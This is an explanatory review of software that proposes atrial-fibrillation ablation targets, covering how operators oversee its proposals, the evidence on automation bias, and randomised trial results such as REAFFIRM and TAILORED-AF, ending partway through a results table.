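# Human oversight of software that proposes ablation targets in the heart, and the evidence on automation bias

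## Catheter ablation, uncertain targets and automation bias

Catheter ablation is a treatment for abnormal heart rhythms. A physician, a cardiac electrophysiologist known as the operator, passes a thin, flexible tube through a blood vessel into the heart and uses energy from its tip to destroy small areas of tissue, leaving scar that does not carry electrical impulses. Operators use ablation mostly to treat atrial fibrillation (AF), the most common rhythm disorder, in which the electrical activity of the heart's two upper chambers, the atria, becomes fast and disorganised.

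In some AF procedures, machine-learning software now helps operators choose where to make the scars. It analyses electrical signals from inside the heart and marks candidate targets, and the operator decides whether to ablate them. That decision is the safeguard against a bad proposal. Its effectiveness depends partly on whether anyone can tell a good target from a bad one, and partly on how people behave after seeing the computer's answer.

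### Atrial fibrillation and pulmonary vein isolation

In a normal heartbeat, a single impulse spreads across the atria and they contract together. In atrial fibrillation (AF), each patch of atrial muscle usually fires more than five times a second, out of step with its neighbours, and the atria stop pumping effectively. The interval between activations at a given spot, usually less than 200 milliseconds, is the AF cycle. The *Expert consensus statement on catheter and surgical ablation of atrial fibrillation* (Tzeis, Gerstenfeld and colleagues, 2024), written for four heart-rhythm societies, classifies AF by duration. Paroxysmal AF ends within seven days, with or without treatment. Persistent AF lasts longer than that, and after a year it is called long-standing persistent AF.

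Most episodes of atrial fibrillation start in the pulmonary veins, which bring blood from the lungs to the left atrium. Sleeves of heart muscle extend two to three centimetres into these veins and tend to fire on their own. A rapid burst from a vein can start fibrillation throughout the atrium. Pulmonary vein isolation (PVI), the standard ablation, encloses the openings of the veins in a continuous ring of scar. The veins may keep firing, but the impulses cannot get out. Operators make the scar by heating the tissue with radiofrequency current, by freezing it, or by pulsed field ablation, a newer method that uses short electrical pulses to break down cell membranes. The ring must be complete and go through the full thickness of the wall, which according to Tzeis and colleagues varies from about 2 millimetres at the back of the atrium to 8 at the ridge beside the left upper vein. Heat that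 goes too deep at the back can injure the oesophagus.

PVI works well for many people with paroxysmal AF and much less well for persistent AF. The review *Catheter Ablation for Persistent Atrial Fibrillation* cites early studies in which more than 70% of patients with paroxysmal AF, but only about 20% of those with persistent AF, remained free of arrhythmia after one procedure. It adds that even with modern, more durable lesions, the one-year figure in persistent AF seldom exceeds 43–67%. Baqal, Shafqat and colleagues (2024), in *Ablation Strategies for Persistent Atrial Fibrillation*, report that 50–60% of patients in large randomised trials were in normal rhythm after a single procedure.

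One reason is that AF changes the atrium. Within days the muscle recovers faster after each beat, which lets impulses circulate more easily. Fibrosis (scar-like tissue between the muscle cells) develops over six to twelve months, and the chamber stretches. An atrium in that state can sustain fibrillation without input from the veins, and new triggers may arise elsewhere, for instance in the back wall of the left atrium or in the large vein that enters the right one. A second possible reason is that the ring of scar heals with gaps. *Repeat Ablation for Persistent Atrial Fibrillation* reports that 86% of patients in AF-CAM, a trial of second ablations, had at least some reconnection between veins and atrium, but reconnection did not predict who relapsed after the second procedure. With 56 patients, the trial could not exclude a large effect in either direction (hazard ratio 0.93, 95% confidence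 interval 0.28 to 3.12), so the share of failures caused by gaps remains uncertain. Many patients need more than a first PVI, so operators look for further targets.

### Electrograms and maps

To look for targets, the operator needs to record the heart's electrical activity up close. An ordinary electrocardiogram records the whole heart from the skin. An electrogram comes from electrodes on a catheter that touches the inner wall of the heart, and it mostly reflects the tissue under those electrodes. The trace jumps when a wave of activation passes, and the time of the jump is called the local activation time.

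A mapping system also tracks the catheter and records the position of each electrogram. As the operator sweeps the catheter around the chamber, a computer builds a three-dimensional model of the inner surface and colours it by signal strength or timing. Weak signals often indicate scar. A person or the software can place tags on the model to mark where lesions were made or areas that deserve attention. Mapping produces a lot of data. In *Algorithm-guided personalized pulsed field ablation for persistent atrial fibrillation*, a study of 50 patients at two centres, the investigators aimed to record more than 30,000 points in each left atrium.

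With a regular rhythm, such a map is fairly easy to read because every beat follows the same route, so the system can combine recordings from sites the catheter visited minutes apart. In AF the route changes from one cycle to the next, so only electrodes that record at the same time are strictly comparable. The single jump often breaks up into several small deflections, a pattern called a fractionated electrogram, and it is then unclear which of them marks the local activation. Electrodes also pick up far-field signals from muscle some distance away. These can make it hard to tell even whether a vein is isolated, as De Pooter, Timmers and colleagues (2024) point out in *Validation of a machine learning algorithm to identify pulmonary vein isolation*. The inner and outer surfaces of the heart wall can also fire out of step during AF, and a catheter inside the chamber touches only the inner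 one.

Some groups look for a pattern called spatiotemporal dispersion. The review *AI in the EP lab* describes it as a cluster of at least three neighbouring electrograms whose activations follow one another and together span the whole AF cycle. If the cycle lasts 180 milliseconds, for example, four adjacent electrodes might record activation at 0, 50, 100 and 150 milliseconds, so that some part of that small area is nearly always active. A wave circling beneath the catheter would produce this pattern, but slow conduction through damaged tissue that only relays activity from elsewhere might, in principle, produce it too. The pattern is hard to pick out by eye in a moving display of many traces, which is a large part of the argument for using software.

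### Why nobody can be sure of a target

A reliable marker would depend on knowing what keeps AF going, and there are several competing theories. One is that a few small regions drive the rest of the atria by firing fast or sustaining a rotating wave, so destroying them should stop the fibrillation. Another is that many wandering wavelets keep regenerating as they collide, so no single spot matters much and the operator has to reduce the total area available to them. These theories imply nearly opposite procedures, a few precise lesions or a great many. Tzeis and colleagues accept that local drivers may have a role but conclude that the specific mechanisms are still unknown. They also note that the tools for demonstrating drivers are limited by the same difficulty of timing electrograms in AF.

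Trials of extra lesions have not settled which tissue to target either. Qaqos, Schlindwein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for enhancing the ablation outcomes using recurrence quantification analysis*, report that operators have tried targeting the fastest-firing sites, fractionated electrograms and rotating waves, and that success rates remain disappointing. *Phenotype-Guided Management of Atrial Fibrillation in Heart Failure* reviews the main randomised trials. STAR AF II showed no benefit from adding lines of scar or ablating fractionated electrograms, and CAPLA showed no overall benefit from isolating the back wall. In DECAAF II, operators targeted fibrosis seen on magnetic resonance imaging; recurrence did not fall, and safety events rose. PROMPT-AF, which enrolled 495 patients with persistent AF, was the exception. After PVI plus a fixed set of extra lesions, 70.7% of patients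 stayed free of arrhythmia without drugs, against 61.5% after PVI alone. But every patient in the intervention arm had the same anatomical plan, so the result is little help in identifying which tissue sustains AF in a particular person.

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* cites the randomised TAILORED-AF trial as showing that software targeting tailored to each patient has an advantage over PVI alone. However, according to *Catheter Ablation in Atrial Fibrillation*, the 2023 American guideline rates the value of ablating targets beyond PVI as uncertain. In *Ablation for Atrial Fibrillation*, Spath, Martin and colleagues (2025) still find it unclear "what, if any" treatment beyond PVI helps, and which patients benefit.

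Experts also read the same recordings differently. In *Cycle Length Evaluation in Persistent Atrial Fibrillation Using Kernel Density Estimation*, two operators measured the cycle length in the same electrograms from persistent AF. Their measurements were within 20 milliseconds of each other in about 90% of segments, but overall reliability was only moderate (an intraclass correlation of 0.696, where 1 is perfect agreement). Deciding whether to ablate a region is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the nearest evidence on how well experts agree about it comes from a different arrhythmia and a different treatment.

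*Interobserver variability in target definition for stereotactic arrhythmia radioablation* had ten electrophysiologists outline targets for radiation treatment of ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers. Their agreement was measured with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. A score of 1 means the outlines are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. The mean was 0.97 for the spinal canal, which a trained person can see on a scan, but 0.40 for the arrhythmia targets. At 0.40, two outlines of equal size would share about 40% of their volume. Since the same people used the same drawing tool for both tasks, most of the disagreement must have come from deciding what the target was. The study covered only three patients' targets and allowed no advanced techniques. Results may differ for atrial fibrillation,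 though a less well understood arrhythmia seems unlikely to produce more agreement.

Much of the software that proposes ablation targets learns from experts. Ramanathan and Trayanova (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist*, stress that the "truth" in training data is often an expert reading or a stand-in outcome, and that a model learns to reproduce that reference, whatever the underlying mechanism. Software can therefore make the reading of electrograms more consistent without making it more correct. A proposal can also be wrong in two ways. The region may lack the pattern that the software is built to find, for example because of noise or poor contact, and an attentive operator can catch this by looking at the traces. Or the pattern may be present in tissue that plays no part in sustaining AF, which no one in the room can verify at the time.

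### Automation bias, and reliance that is too great or too small

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when the advice is wrong. The usual formal definition, by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes this definition and divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds.

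A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. Suppose the software marks a patch on the front wall of the left atrium because one electrode has lost contact and is recording noise. The operator, who would have dismissed those traces without the mark, ablates the patch. This destroys muscle, and the new scar can cause new arrhythmias. *Pulmonary Vein Isolation Alone Versus Adjunctive Ablation for Paroxysmal Atrial Fibrillation* reports that in the VOLCANO trial of paroxysmal AF, ablating low-voltage areas brought no benefit, and ablation-induced atrial tachycardias were more frequent at longer follow-up (71% against 32%).

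An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. An operator makes this error by inspecting only the marked regions and missing an unmarked one whose traces they would have noticed without the software. The same error could happen with a safety system used in a related procedure. *Automatic algorithmic driven monitoring of atrioventricular nodal re-entrant tachycardia ablation* describes a program that switches off the energy when it detects danger to the heart's normal conduction system. The program can fail to detect AF, during which it is unsafe to continue, and an operator who waited for it to switch off the energy would then burn for too long. Its developers insist that an electrophysiologist keep watching.

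Over-reliance and under-reliance describe a habit over many decisions. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets, 80 of them are sound, and somebody knows which 80. An operator who accepts all 100 is over-relying on the software. One who distrusts it and rejects 50 is under-relying on it, and has rejected at least 30 sound targets. Counting acceptances can't establish that reliance is right, because an operator who accepts exactly 80 may have accepted all 20 of the bad ones.

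Automation complacency is closely related to automation bias. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* uses the term for lapses in catching errors, which are most likely when a system is usually reliable, the user is doing several tasks at once and the shift is nearly over. An ablation late in the day could easily meet all three conditions.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where pilots had to supervise systems that did more and more of the flying. In an influential 1997 analysis, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation, or relying on it too much, from disuse, or neglecting it when it would help. John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that trust should match what a system can and cannot do, and that simply raising trust is a mistake. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic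 surgery*, trace this research and its practical result, which is that the US aviation regulator urges pilots to keep up their manual flying and check that automated outputs are reasonable.

Linda Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to think hard about what they have, an explanation quoted in *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease consultation. This could happen wherever a computer offers an answer, and researchers later looked for it in the reading of mammograms and electrocardiograms and in drug prescribing. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both omission and commission errors when prescribing alerts were wrong.

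A pilot can usually compare one instrument with another, and a prescriber can look up a drug interaction, but an operator performing ablation has no second source to check whether a patch of atrium is sustaining AF. This could make operators rely more on the software or be more sceptical of it. No published study appears to have measured automation bias among operators performing ablation. *AI-driven voltage map analysis for optimizing catheter ablation strategy in atrial fibrillation*, a proof-of-concept study of software for AF ablation, lists the interaction between AI and operator among the things still to be evaluated. For now, estimates of how often operators would follow a wrong proposal have to come from other kinds of clinicians doing other tasks.

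### When software and physician disagree, and when they agree

The most useful scheme here for classifying physicians' mistakes when working with AI comes from a team led by Rosenbacke. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* describes and extends it. The scheme compares the physician's judgment before seeing the software's advice, the advice itself, and the physician's final decision.

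Under the scheme, a false conflict error occurs when the operator rightly judges a region not worth ablating but gives way after the software marks it. This is the clearest form of automation bias. In a true conflict error, the software is right and the operator overrides it. Repeated true conflict errors amount to under-reliance.

A false confirmation error occurs when the operator and the software are both wrong and agree. Nothing prompts a second look, and the procedure record will show an accepted proposal like any other. Asking a human to approve each lesion gives no protection here, and in AF the risk may be higher than elsewhere, because software that has learned from electrophysiologists' labels is likely to share electrophysiologists' mistakes. (The reply adds a rarer oddity, in which physician and software are both right and the physician then switches to a wrong answer. This happened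 in 3.9% of the cases in its dataset.)

The scheme works only if the physician forms an opinion before seeing the software's proposals. If the proposals are already on the map when the physician starts reading the electrograms, there is no first opinion to compare them with. If a wrong proposal then leads to a lesion, nobody can tell afterwards whether the software changed the physician's mind or the physician would have chosen the same target anyway.

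## How a proposal becomes a lesion, step by step

The order of events during a procedure determines whether operators form an opinion before they see the software's proposal. This section follows Volta AF-Xplorer II, made by the French company Volta Medical, because US regulators have allowed its sale and a randomised trial tested its first version. The software looks for spatiotemporal dispersion in patients with AF or atrial tachycardia, a fast atrial rhythm that is more regular than AF.

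The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) cleared Volta Medical's product in September and released the company's summary of it (K251518). Volta Medical describes a computer that stands outside the sterile area and receives signals from one of three recording or mapping systems. Staff control it with a keyboard and mouse, and can show its output on a large screen in the operating room. An operator in sterile gloves can't touch the keyboard, so a colleague has to use it. The company lists the users as electrophysiologists, medical personnel such as biomedical engineers and nurses, and hospital administrators.

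### Placing the catheter and recording the signal

The operator first steers a mapping catheter, which carries many small electrodes, to a patch of the atrial wall and holds it there for a few seconds. Nair, Gabrah and colleagues mapped both atria of 25 patients this way with the previous version of the software, taking 14 minutes on average (*Artificial Intelligence–guided Extra-pulmonary Vein Repeat Ablation with the Pentaspline Pulsed Field Ablation*, 2026).

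The software cannot mark a patch that the catheter never visited, so an operator may mistake an unrecorded part of the map for a harmless one. The operator can check coverage on the three-dimensional model, which shows where the catheter has been, and the traces give some indication of whether the electrodes are touching the wall. A nurse or engineer can check that the software supports the catheter. Volta Medical shortened the list of supported catheters for AF-Xplorer II, and only one circular catheter with 20 electrodes remains on it.

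The patient also has to be in arrhythmia during the recording. Nair and colleagues induced AF in six of their patients. The tissue that sustains an induced episode may differ from the tissue that sustains the patient's spontaneous episodes, and the operator cannot tell from the recording whether it does.

The software then takes 1.5 seconds of signal from each pair of neighbouring electrodes, sampled 1,000 times a second. It uses pairs because subtracting one electrode's signal from its neighbour's removes much of the far-field activity that reaches both. The first version, VX1, used ten pairs from the mapping catheter, with electrodes 2 to 3 millimetres apart, according to Innolitics' *K201298*, an online copy of the 2020 FDA summary.

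If the AF cycle lasts 180 milliseconds, 1.5 seconds covers about eight cycles. That is a small sample of a rhythm whose route keeps changing, so a pattern in one sample may be gone in the next. The operator can hold the catheter still and watch whether the pattern persists. Anyone in the room who can read the displayed electrograms and surface electrocardiogram can also look for noise, or for a trace that has gone flat because an electrode has lost contact.

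### Running the classifiers

The software performs the next step alone. Its classifiers, programs that sort signals into categories, label each electrode pair as showing dispersion or not. Nair and colleagues name two kinds in the previous version. A gradient-boosting model adds up the results of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. A convolutional neural network learns from examples which shapes in the signal matter. The software combines their results into one answer. Volta Medical updated the classifiers for AF-Xplorer II, but its summary does not name the new ones.

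Nobody in the room can inspect this calculation, but they can check its answer against the definition of dispersion by looking at whether the activations at neighbouring pairs together fill the cycle. In the 2020 summary, Volta Medical explains that, unlike ordinary fractionation, dispersion requires the small deflections to occur at different moments at neighbouring electrodes and the affected electrodes to form a well-defined cluster. A region where several traces are all ragged at the same instant therefore does not qualify.

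Anyone making this check needs to know the cycle length. The software displays an estimate computed from the mapping catheter and a second catheter in the coronary sinus, a vein that runs along the back of the heart. An error in this estimate could mislead the person checking, because activations spread over 150 milliseconds fill 94% of a 160-millisecond cycle but only 75% of a 200-millisecond one. A careful operator would measure a few cycles by hand first, though hand measurements differ too, as in the earlier comparison of two operators.

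### From a colour to a tag

AF-Xplorer II uses red to mark an electrode pair with a high likelihood of dispersion, where the previous version had separate colours for high and very high. It also adds a gauge that slowly fills when the dispersion at a pair stays consistent in time and intensity. Volta Medical intends the gauge to pick out a smaller set of highly stable sites when a map is crowded with tags. A stable signal is less likely to be a passing artefact, but it is weaker evidence that the tissue sustains AF, since activity relayed from elsewhere may also be steady.

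The software marks dispersion as present or absent for each pair, and the summary describes no third result for a signal too poor to read. A pair without a colour could be resting on muscle that lacks the pattern or barely touching the wall, and only someone who looks at the traces can tell which.

Nair and colleagues describe visual and audio cues that come while the operator is still holding the catheter in place, so the operator receives the software's output at about the same time as the electrograms. To form an independent judgement, the operator would have to read the traces with the colours hidden or ignored.

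A red signal on the software's screen still has to be marked on the map of the heart, which staff can do by hand with any of the compatible systems. In *AI-guided spatiotemporal dispersion mapping for individualized ablation in an all-comer cohort*, a study of 26 patients at one centre, the investigators used the software beside another company's mapping system. When the software alerted the examiner, the team marked the corresponding segment on that system's map. Someone has to work out which part of the catheter the alert refers to and find the same spot on a different screen. They may misplace the tag, but they may also look at the traces and decide not to place it.

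Automatic tagging works only with EnSite X, a mapping system made by Abbott, because it needs a two-way digital connection. EnSite X supplies the position of each electrode pair, and the software's tags then appear on its map. This should prevent copying errors, but a tag can appear without anyone choosing to place it, so a person has to notice a bad tag and remove it. Volta Medical describes the tags as marking a "validated dispersion area" but does not explain who or what validates it.

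There is little published evidence on how well automatic tags match manual ones. Volta Medical introduced automatic tagging in 2023 with VX1+. In the FDA summary for that version, the company reported reliable tagging with no added risk or procedure time in 22 patients treated by four operators at one centre. For AF-Xplorer II, experts compared automatic maps with manual ones and found the automatic maps satisfactory, with no significant deviation. Volta Medical gives no figures for that comparison, such as how many tags differed.

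With manual tagging, the person at the mapping system may be an engineer or a nurse. The FDA summary does not divide the work among the listed users, so the hospital has to. If an engineer tags the map while the electrophysiologist moves the catheter, the engineer makes the first decision about each proposal, and the electrophysiologist later sees only those that became tags. That can work well if the engineer reads electrograms competently and mentions the doubtful ones. If not, the electrophysiologist is approving a map after the engineer has discarded some of the evidence.

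### Delivering the lesion, or not

The software's role ends once it has tagged a region. It does not control the ablation catheter, and the operator decides whether to ablate the region, how much of it, and in what order.

Nair and colleagues first checked whether the pulmonary veins were still isolated, and isolated them again where necessary. They then centred the ablation catheter, whose tip opens into the shape of a basket or a flower, on each region of dispersion and used pulsed field ablation. An ultrasound probe inside the heart showed whether the catheter was touching the wall.

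A tag marks a location, and the operator determines the size of the lesion. The electrodes behind a proposal may be only a few millimetres apart, but the ablation catheter is far wider. *Algorithm-guided personalized pulsed field ablation for persistent atrial fibrillation* used a 31-millimetre catheter. At that size, a lesion centred on a small cluster of red signals will also destroy tissue that the software never marked. Point-by-point radiofrequency ablation follows the shape of a region more closely and gives the operator more chances to stop.

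Operators can also weigh facts that the software does not have. Its inputs are electrical signals and, with EnSite X, the positions of the electrodes, but not the thickness of the heart wall or the position of the oesophagus. Pulsed field energy near the ring around a heart valve can make a coronary artery spasm, so Nair and colleagues gave nitroglycerin before ablating there. An operator might reasonably decline a proposal in such a place even if the signal fits the definition.

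The proposals the operator rejected are the hardest part to reconstruct afterwards. Nair and colleagues report that they targeted dispersion in all 25 patients, with an average of 56 applications of energy, but they do not count the tags they rejected. They also show a map made after ablation. Such a map can confirm that the dispersion has gone, but not that the tissue had been sustaining AF, because an adequate scar would remove the pattern either way.

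### What the classifiers learned from experts

A signal that the software colours red resembles those that experts called dispersed. Volta Medical built the first version by supervised learning, which adjusts a program until its answers match the correct ones supplied with many examples. The examples were 275,020 electrogram recordings, each 1.5 seconds long. For AF-Xplorer II, the company added recordings, procedures and experts, but it does not give the new size of the set.

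The 2020 summary describes three tests of whether VX1 had learned the experts' judgement. In the simplest, Volta Medical divided the training set into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. The accuracy was above 89%, so roughly one answer in ten may have differed from the label. This accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the recordings were dispersed. If only one in five was, a program that never reported dispersion would score 80%. The company also doesn't state whether it kept all the recordings from one patient in the same part. If it didn't, the test may have been easier than judging recordings from a new patient.

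In another test, three experts with unlimited time each judged 14,370 electrograms. They agreed strongly with one another and with VX1, although the summary gives no figures. This is compatible with the evidence that experts disagree about targets, because the task was narrower. The experts only had to say whether a recording met a definition. An operator deciding where to ablate also has to decide whether meeting the definition matters.

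The test most relevant to oversight compared VX1 with clinicians working under time pressure. Two experts with unlimited time agreed on a label for each of 1,020 electrograms. Then 28 cardiac electrophysiologists, who had attended a full-day seminar on dispersion, classified the same recordings with up to 17 seconds for each. VX1 agreed with the experts more often than the electrophysiologists did. Using all the allotted time would have taken almost five hours, so fatigue may have lowered the electrophysiologists' scores. It is also unclear from the summary whether the two experts had helped to label VX1's training data, which would have favoured the software.

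Even with those reservations, the result gives reason to doubt that operators can catch the software's errors by eye. During a procedure the catheter stays in one place for a few seconds, less time than the participants had. An operator who disagrees with a red signal after a quick look at the traces may well be wrong about whether dispersion is present. Operators are more likely to have an advantage in recognising a poor recording or knowing the patient's anatomy.

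The software may also agree with experts for reasons that they would reject. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* (Gerlt, Chaudhary and Olafiranye, 2026) illustrates this problem, called shortcut learning, with an invented example. If most of the AF recordings in a training set had a heart rate near 88 beats a minute, a model might learn to recognise that rate and miss AF in patients whose hearts beat faster or slower. Something similar could happen with dispersion if most of the positive examples came from one type of catheter. Testing the model on recordings from the same source would not reveal the problem.

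The software's training labels did not include whether ablating a site had helped the patient, so it reproduces a judgement about a signal and does not predict the effect of destroying the tissue. An operator who rereads the traces and agrees with a proposal is only repeating that judgement.

Evidence about patients has to come from trials, which assess the whole strategy of ablating the marked regions rather than any single mark. That evidence also depends on the software version. Gerlt and colleagues report that the developers had to freeze the model in 2020 for the TAILORED-AF trial. According to the FDA (2025) summary for AF-Xplorer, that product uses the same primary algorithm as the trial's VX1 software. Its successor, AF-Xplorer II, has newer classifiers and a larger training set. Volta Medical used expert assessment to compare the two versions' maps and did not run another trial with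 patients.

### Rankings, directions and heart models

Other tools give the operator advice in a different form, and this changes what there is to judge.

Ockham, from Boston Scientific, compares regions of the left atrium with one another after the operator has mapped the whole chamber during AF. Spath and colleagues describe it as artificial intelligence that ranks regions and is available for research. The investigators in the 50-patient study call it a deterministic algorithm based on physiology. The steps they describe fit the second label, because they are fixed measurements and thresholds.

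Ockham first keeps only electrograms that remain consistent for at least three cycles, with more than 60% similarity in shape and in timing across the electrodes. From these it calculates the local cycle length, which is the interval between activations measured across the 64 electrodes of the mapping catheter. It also calculates the duty cycle, which is the percentage of that interval during which at least part of the catheter records activity. If the local cycle lasts 140 milliseconds and part of the catheter records activity for 130 of them, the duty cycle is 93%. Ockham highlights regions that combine the shortest local cycle lengths with a duty cycle above 90%.

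In their illustrated example, the investigators selected electrograms with a duty cycle of 95 to 100% and a local cycle length of 115 to 141 milliseconds. The operator can see these limits and ask what would happen if they changed. Anyone with the electrograms could also check both measurements by hand. One weakness is that the "shortest" cycle length is relative to the rest of the map, so some region will be the fastest in any atrium, including one in which no small region is sustaining the AF. The investigators caution that nobody has independently validated that the algorithm identifies the causes of AF.

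The first map highlighted a median of four regions per patient. If AF continued after ablation, the operator could make a new map, which added a median of two. The study also gives rare evidence of how much discretion operators have in turning a proposal into lesions. The algorithm highlighted part of the back wall of the left atrium in 30 patients. Operators isolated the whole back wall in 19 of them and ablated only the highlighted part in the other 11. Under the protocol, operators were meant to avoid leaving gaps between neighbouring lesions or between a lesion and an anatomical boundary, which may explain some of the larger scars. They also had to use X-ray imaging to confirm that the ablation catheter was over the right region, because the mapping system showed the early version of the catheter only crudely.

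Directional guidance works without a map. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and real-time directional guidance in arrhythmia management*, describes a system that takes the electrograms at the catheter's current position, filters out noise, tracks the passing waves and calculates which way the operator should move the catheter. It recalculates within seconds as the catheter moves, until the directions converge on a candidate site. This could suit AF better than mapping, because a map takes many minutes to build and the rhythm may change in that time. Narayan also proposes training such systems on physiological measurements and the known results of earlier cases, instead of relying only on expert readings.

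The published case is a 67-year-old woman whose persistent AF had returned after three ablations. From several starting points, the directions led to the same place at the front of the left atrium. Ablation there stopped the AF, and she had none a year later. A single case cannot establish that the site was the cause, or how often the method would fail. An operator could check a proposed site by moving the catheter elsewhere and seeing whether the new directions lead back to it. Agreement would make a random error less likely, but a systematic error in the model could lead to the same wrong site from every starting point. Because there is no map, the operator cannot compare the site with other candidates or see what the catheter passed over.

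Patient-specific heart models produce ablation targets before the procedure. *A paradigm shift toward full-cycle management of atrial fibrillation* describes how software traces the atria on a patient's scan and the team uses the result to build a digital twin, a computer model of that person's heart. One reason to do this in persistent AF is the theory, summarised in *Towards mechanisms-driven strategy for persistent atrial fibrillation ablation*, that fibrosis allows waves to keep circling through the same tissue. A model that includes the fibrosis can simulate these waves, so the team can add virtual lesions, see whether the simulated AF stops, and compare different sets of lesions.

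*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* cites a multicentre randomised study in patients with persistent AF as evidence that this method is feasible and can predict the most effective lesions. Such a prediction goes further than a label of dispersion because it concerns the effect of ablation. But it is a prediction about the model, so its value for the patient depends on how closely the model matches the patient's atria. A scan shows the shape of the atria and some of the scar. It does not directly show how fast each patch conducts or how soon it recovers, so the modellers have to assume or estimate these values.

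A plan made in advance is easier to oversee because the operator can study it for as long as necessary, ask a colleague, and compare it with the scan while no patient is waiting on the table. During the procedure, the operator can check whether the anatomy matches and whether the electrograms at a planned site look abnormal. Rerunning the simulation with different assumptions would test the plan more thoroughly, but the modelling team would have to do it, and the operator would have to ask before the procedure.

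Of these tools, AF-Xplorer II with manual tagging leaves the operator the most to decide. The operator chooses where to record, which signals to tag, how to join the tags into regions and where to put the lesions. With automatic tagging, the software chooses which signals to tag. Ockham compares the regions and usually leaves the operator a handful to accept, extend or refuse. A heart model can supply the entire set of lesions, and directional guidance leads the operator to a single site. Having more to decide does not make the decisions easier to check. Ockham's two measurements are probably the easiest to verify, while directional guidance gives the operator the least to verify it against.

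## What trials of software-guided ablation show

Trials can show whether patients do better on average when operators ablate the regions that software marks. Most trials of AF ablation disregard the first three months, called the blanking period, because ablation itself often provokes arrhythmias that settle as the heart heals. After that, they count any documented episode longer than 30 seconds as a recurrence. Some trials count only AF, while others also count atrial tachycardia. The result of the main trial of Volta Medical's software depends on which arrhythmias are counted.

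### Rotor mapping

An older kind of software also proposed targets, and operators ablated them for years before the results of the randomised trials came out. The method, focal impulse and rotor modulation (FIRM), was based on the theory that a few small sources sustain AF. The operator opened a basket of 64 electrodes inside the atrium, and a computer turned the recordings into an animation of rotors, which are waves that keep turning around one spot, and focal sources, from which activity spreads outward. The operator then ablated these sites.

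In CONFIRM, an early non-randomised comparison of 92 patients, 82.4% of those who had FIRM ablation were free of AF after a median of nine months, against 44.9% of those who had conventional ablation. The review *Targeting the Substrate in Ablation of Persistent Atrial Fibrillation* gives these figures and reports that the advantage lasted three years. Another review, *Linking Electrical Drivers With Atrial Cardiomyopathy*, reports similar results from more than ten sites. But a meta-analysis of ten studies, cited in the first review, found that only 59.2% of patients with non-paroxysmal AF were free of it after one procedure, and the results varied widely between studies.

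Randomised trials did not confirm the benefit. REAFFIRM compared conventional ablation with and without FIRM in persistent AF. *Prospective Randomized Trial of Rotor Ablation vs Conventional Ablation* (Brachmann, Vogtmann and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 350 patients from 18 centres. Between three and twelve months after the procedure, 69.3% of the FIRM group and 67.5% of the conventional group had no AF or atrial tachycardia. Fornell (2019) covered the first presentation of these results at a conference in May 2019, six years before the journal article appeared.

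REAFFIRM also shows how an operator's discretion can complicate a trial. Brachmann told the conference that operators could add further ablation as they saw fit, and that they did so in 41% of the FIRM group and 49% of the other group (Healio, 2019). Patients who had FIRM and PVI with nothing added did best, at 77.7%, and those who had FIRM, PVI and extra lesions did worst, at 57.7%. Operators may well have added lesions in the patients whose AF was hardest to stop, and the differences between the subgroups could be due to chance (P = 0.09), so the extra lesions did not necessarily do harm.

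A second trial, REDO-FIRM, enrolled patients whose AF had returned after one ablation and whose pulmonary veins had reconnected. Spitzer, Miller and colleagues (2022) report in *Randomized evaluation of redo ablation procedures of atrial fibrillation* that 63.3% of the FIRM group and 59.0% of the conventional group were free of arrhythmia at 12 months, a difference that chance could easily explain. The investigators had planned the trial assuming that conventional ablation would succeed in 40% of patients and FIRM in 60%. FIRM performed about as they had predicted, but conventional ablation did 19 points better.

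FIRMAP AF is the smallest of the three but the most instructive for human oversight. Tilz, Lenz and colleagues (2020), in *Focal Impulse and Rotor Modulation Ablation vs. Pulmonary Vein isolation*, randomised patients with paroxysmal AF to either FIRM ablation without PVI or PVI alone. In the FIRM group, the team mapped each position twice and ablated only the rotors that appeared both times. They then remapped and kept ablating until no rotors remained, or until the AF stopped and they could not restart it. They met this endpoint in every patient, but at 12 months 5 of 16 patients in the FIRM group were free of arrhythmia, compared with 8 of 10 after PVI.

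An operator could have confirmed that the software's target was reproducible and that ablation removed it, and still have given the patient an inferior treatment. Abbott, which sold the system and funded the study, closed the trial after 51 of a planned 170 patients because enrolment was slow. Many patients therefore had no 12-month result. The FIRM group did not have PVI, so the trial could not test whether rotor ablation adds anything to PVI. REAFFIRM and REDO-FIRM did test that, and neither found a benefit. The *Concise Guidelines of the European Cardiac Arrhythmias Society* put rotor ablation in Class III, on the grounds that the evidence points to no benefit.

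### TAILORED-AF

The randomised trial of Volta Medical's software had a better result, at least on its main measure. The company sponsored the trial and ran it from February 2021 to December 2023. The public registration, *Tailored vs. Anatomical Ablation Strategy for Persistent Atrial Fibrillation* (2021), limits the trial to people having their first AF ablation after at least one drug had failed. Their AF had generally lasted between three months and five years, or less than one year in the United States. The trial excluded people with a very enlarged left atrium, so the results may not apply to them.

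According to the summary that Volta Medical submitted to the FDA, 51 operators at 26 centres in five countries treated 370 patients. They performed PVI in all patients and, in 187 of them, also ablated regions where VX1, the first version of the software, detected spatiotemporal dispersion. The operators knew which procedure each patient received, but the patients did not and, according to the registration, neither did the people assessing the outcomes.

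Patients had an electrocardiogram and a 24-hour recording at three, six and twelve months, and recorded their own heart rhythm weekly and whenever they had symptoms. This schedule can miss short episodes, though it should miss them in both groups. The analysis of recurrence left out 13 patients who withdrew during the blanking period.

| Outcome at 12 months | PVI plus software-guided ablation | PVI alone |
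|---|---|---|
| Free of AF after one procedure (main measure) | 88% | 70% |
| Free of any atrial arrhythmia after one procedure | 60% | 60% |
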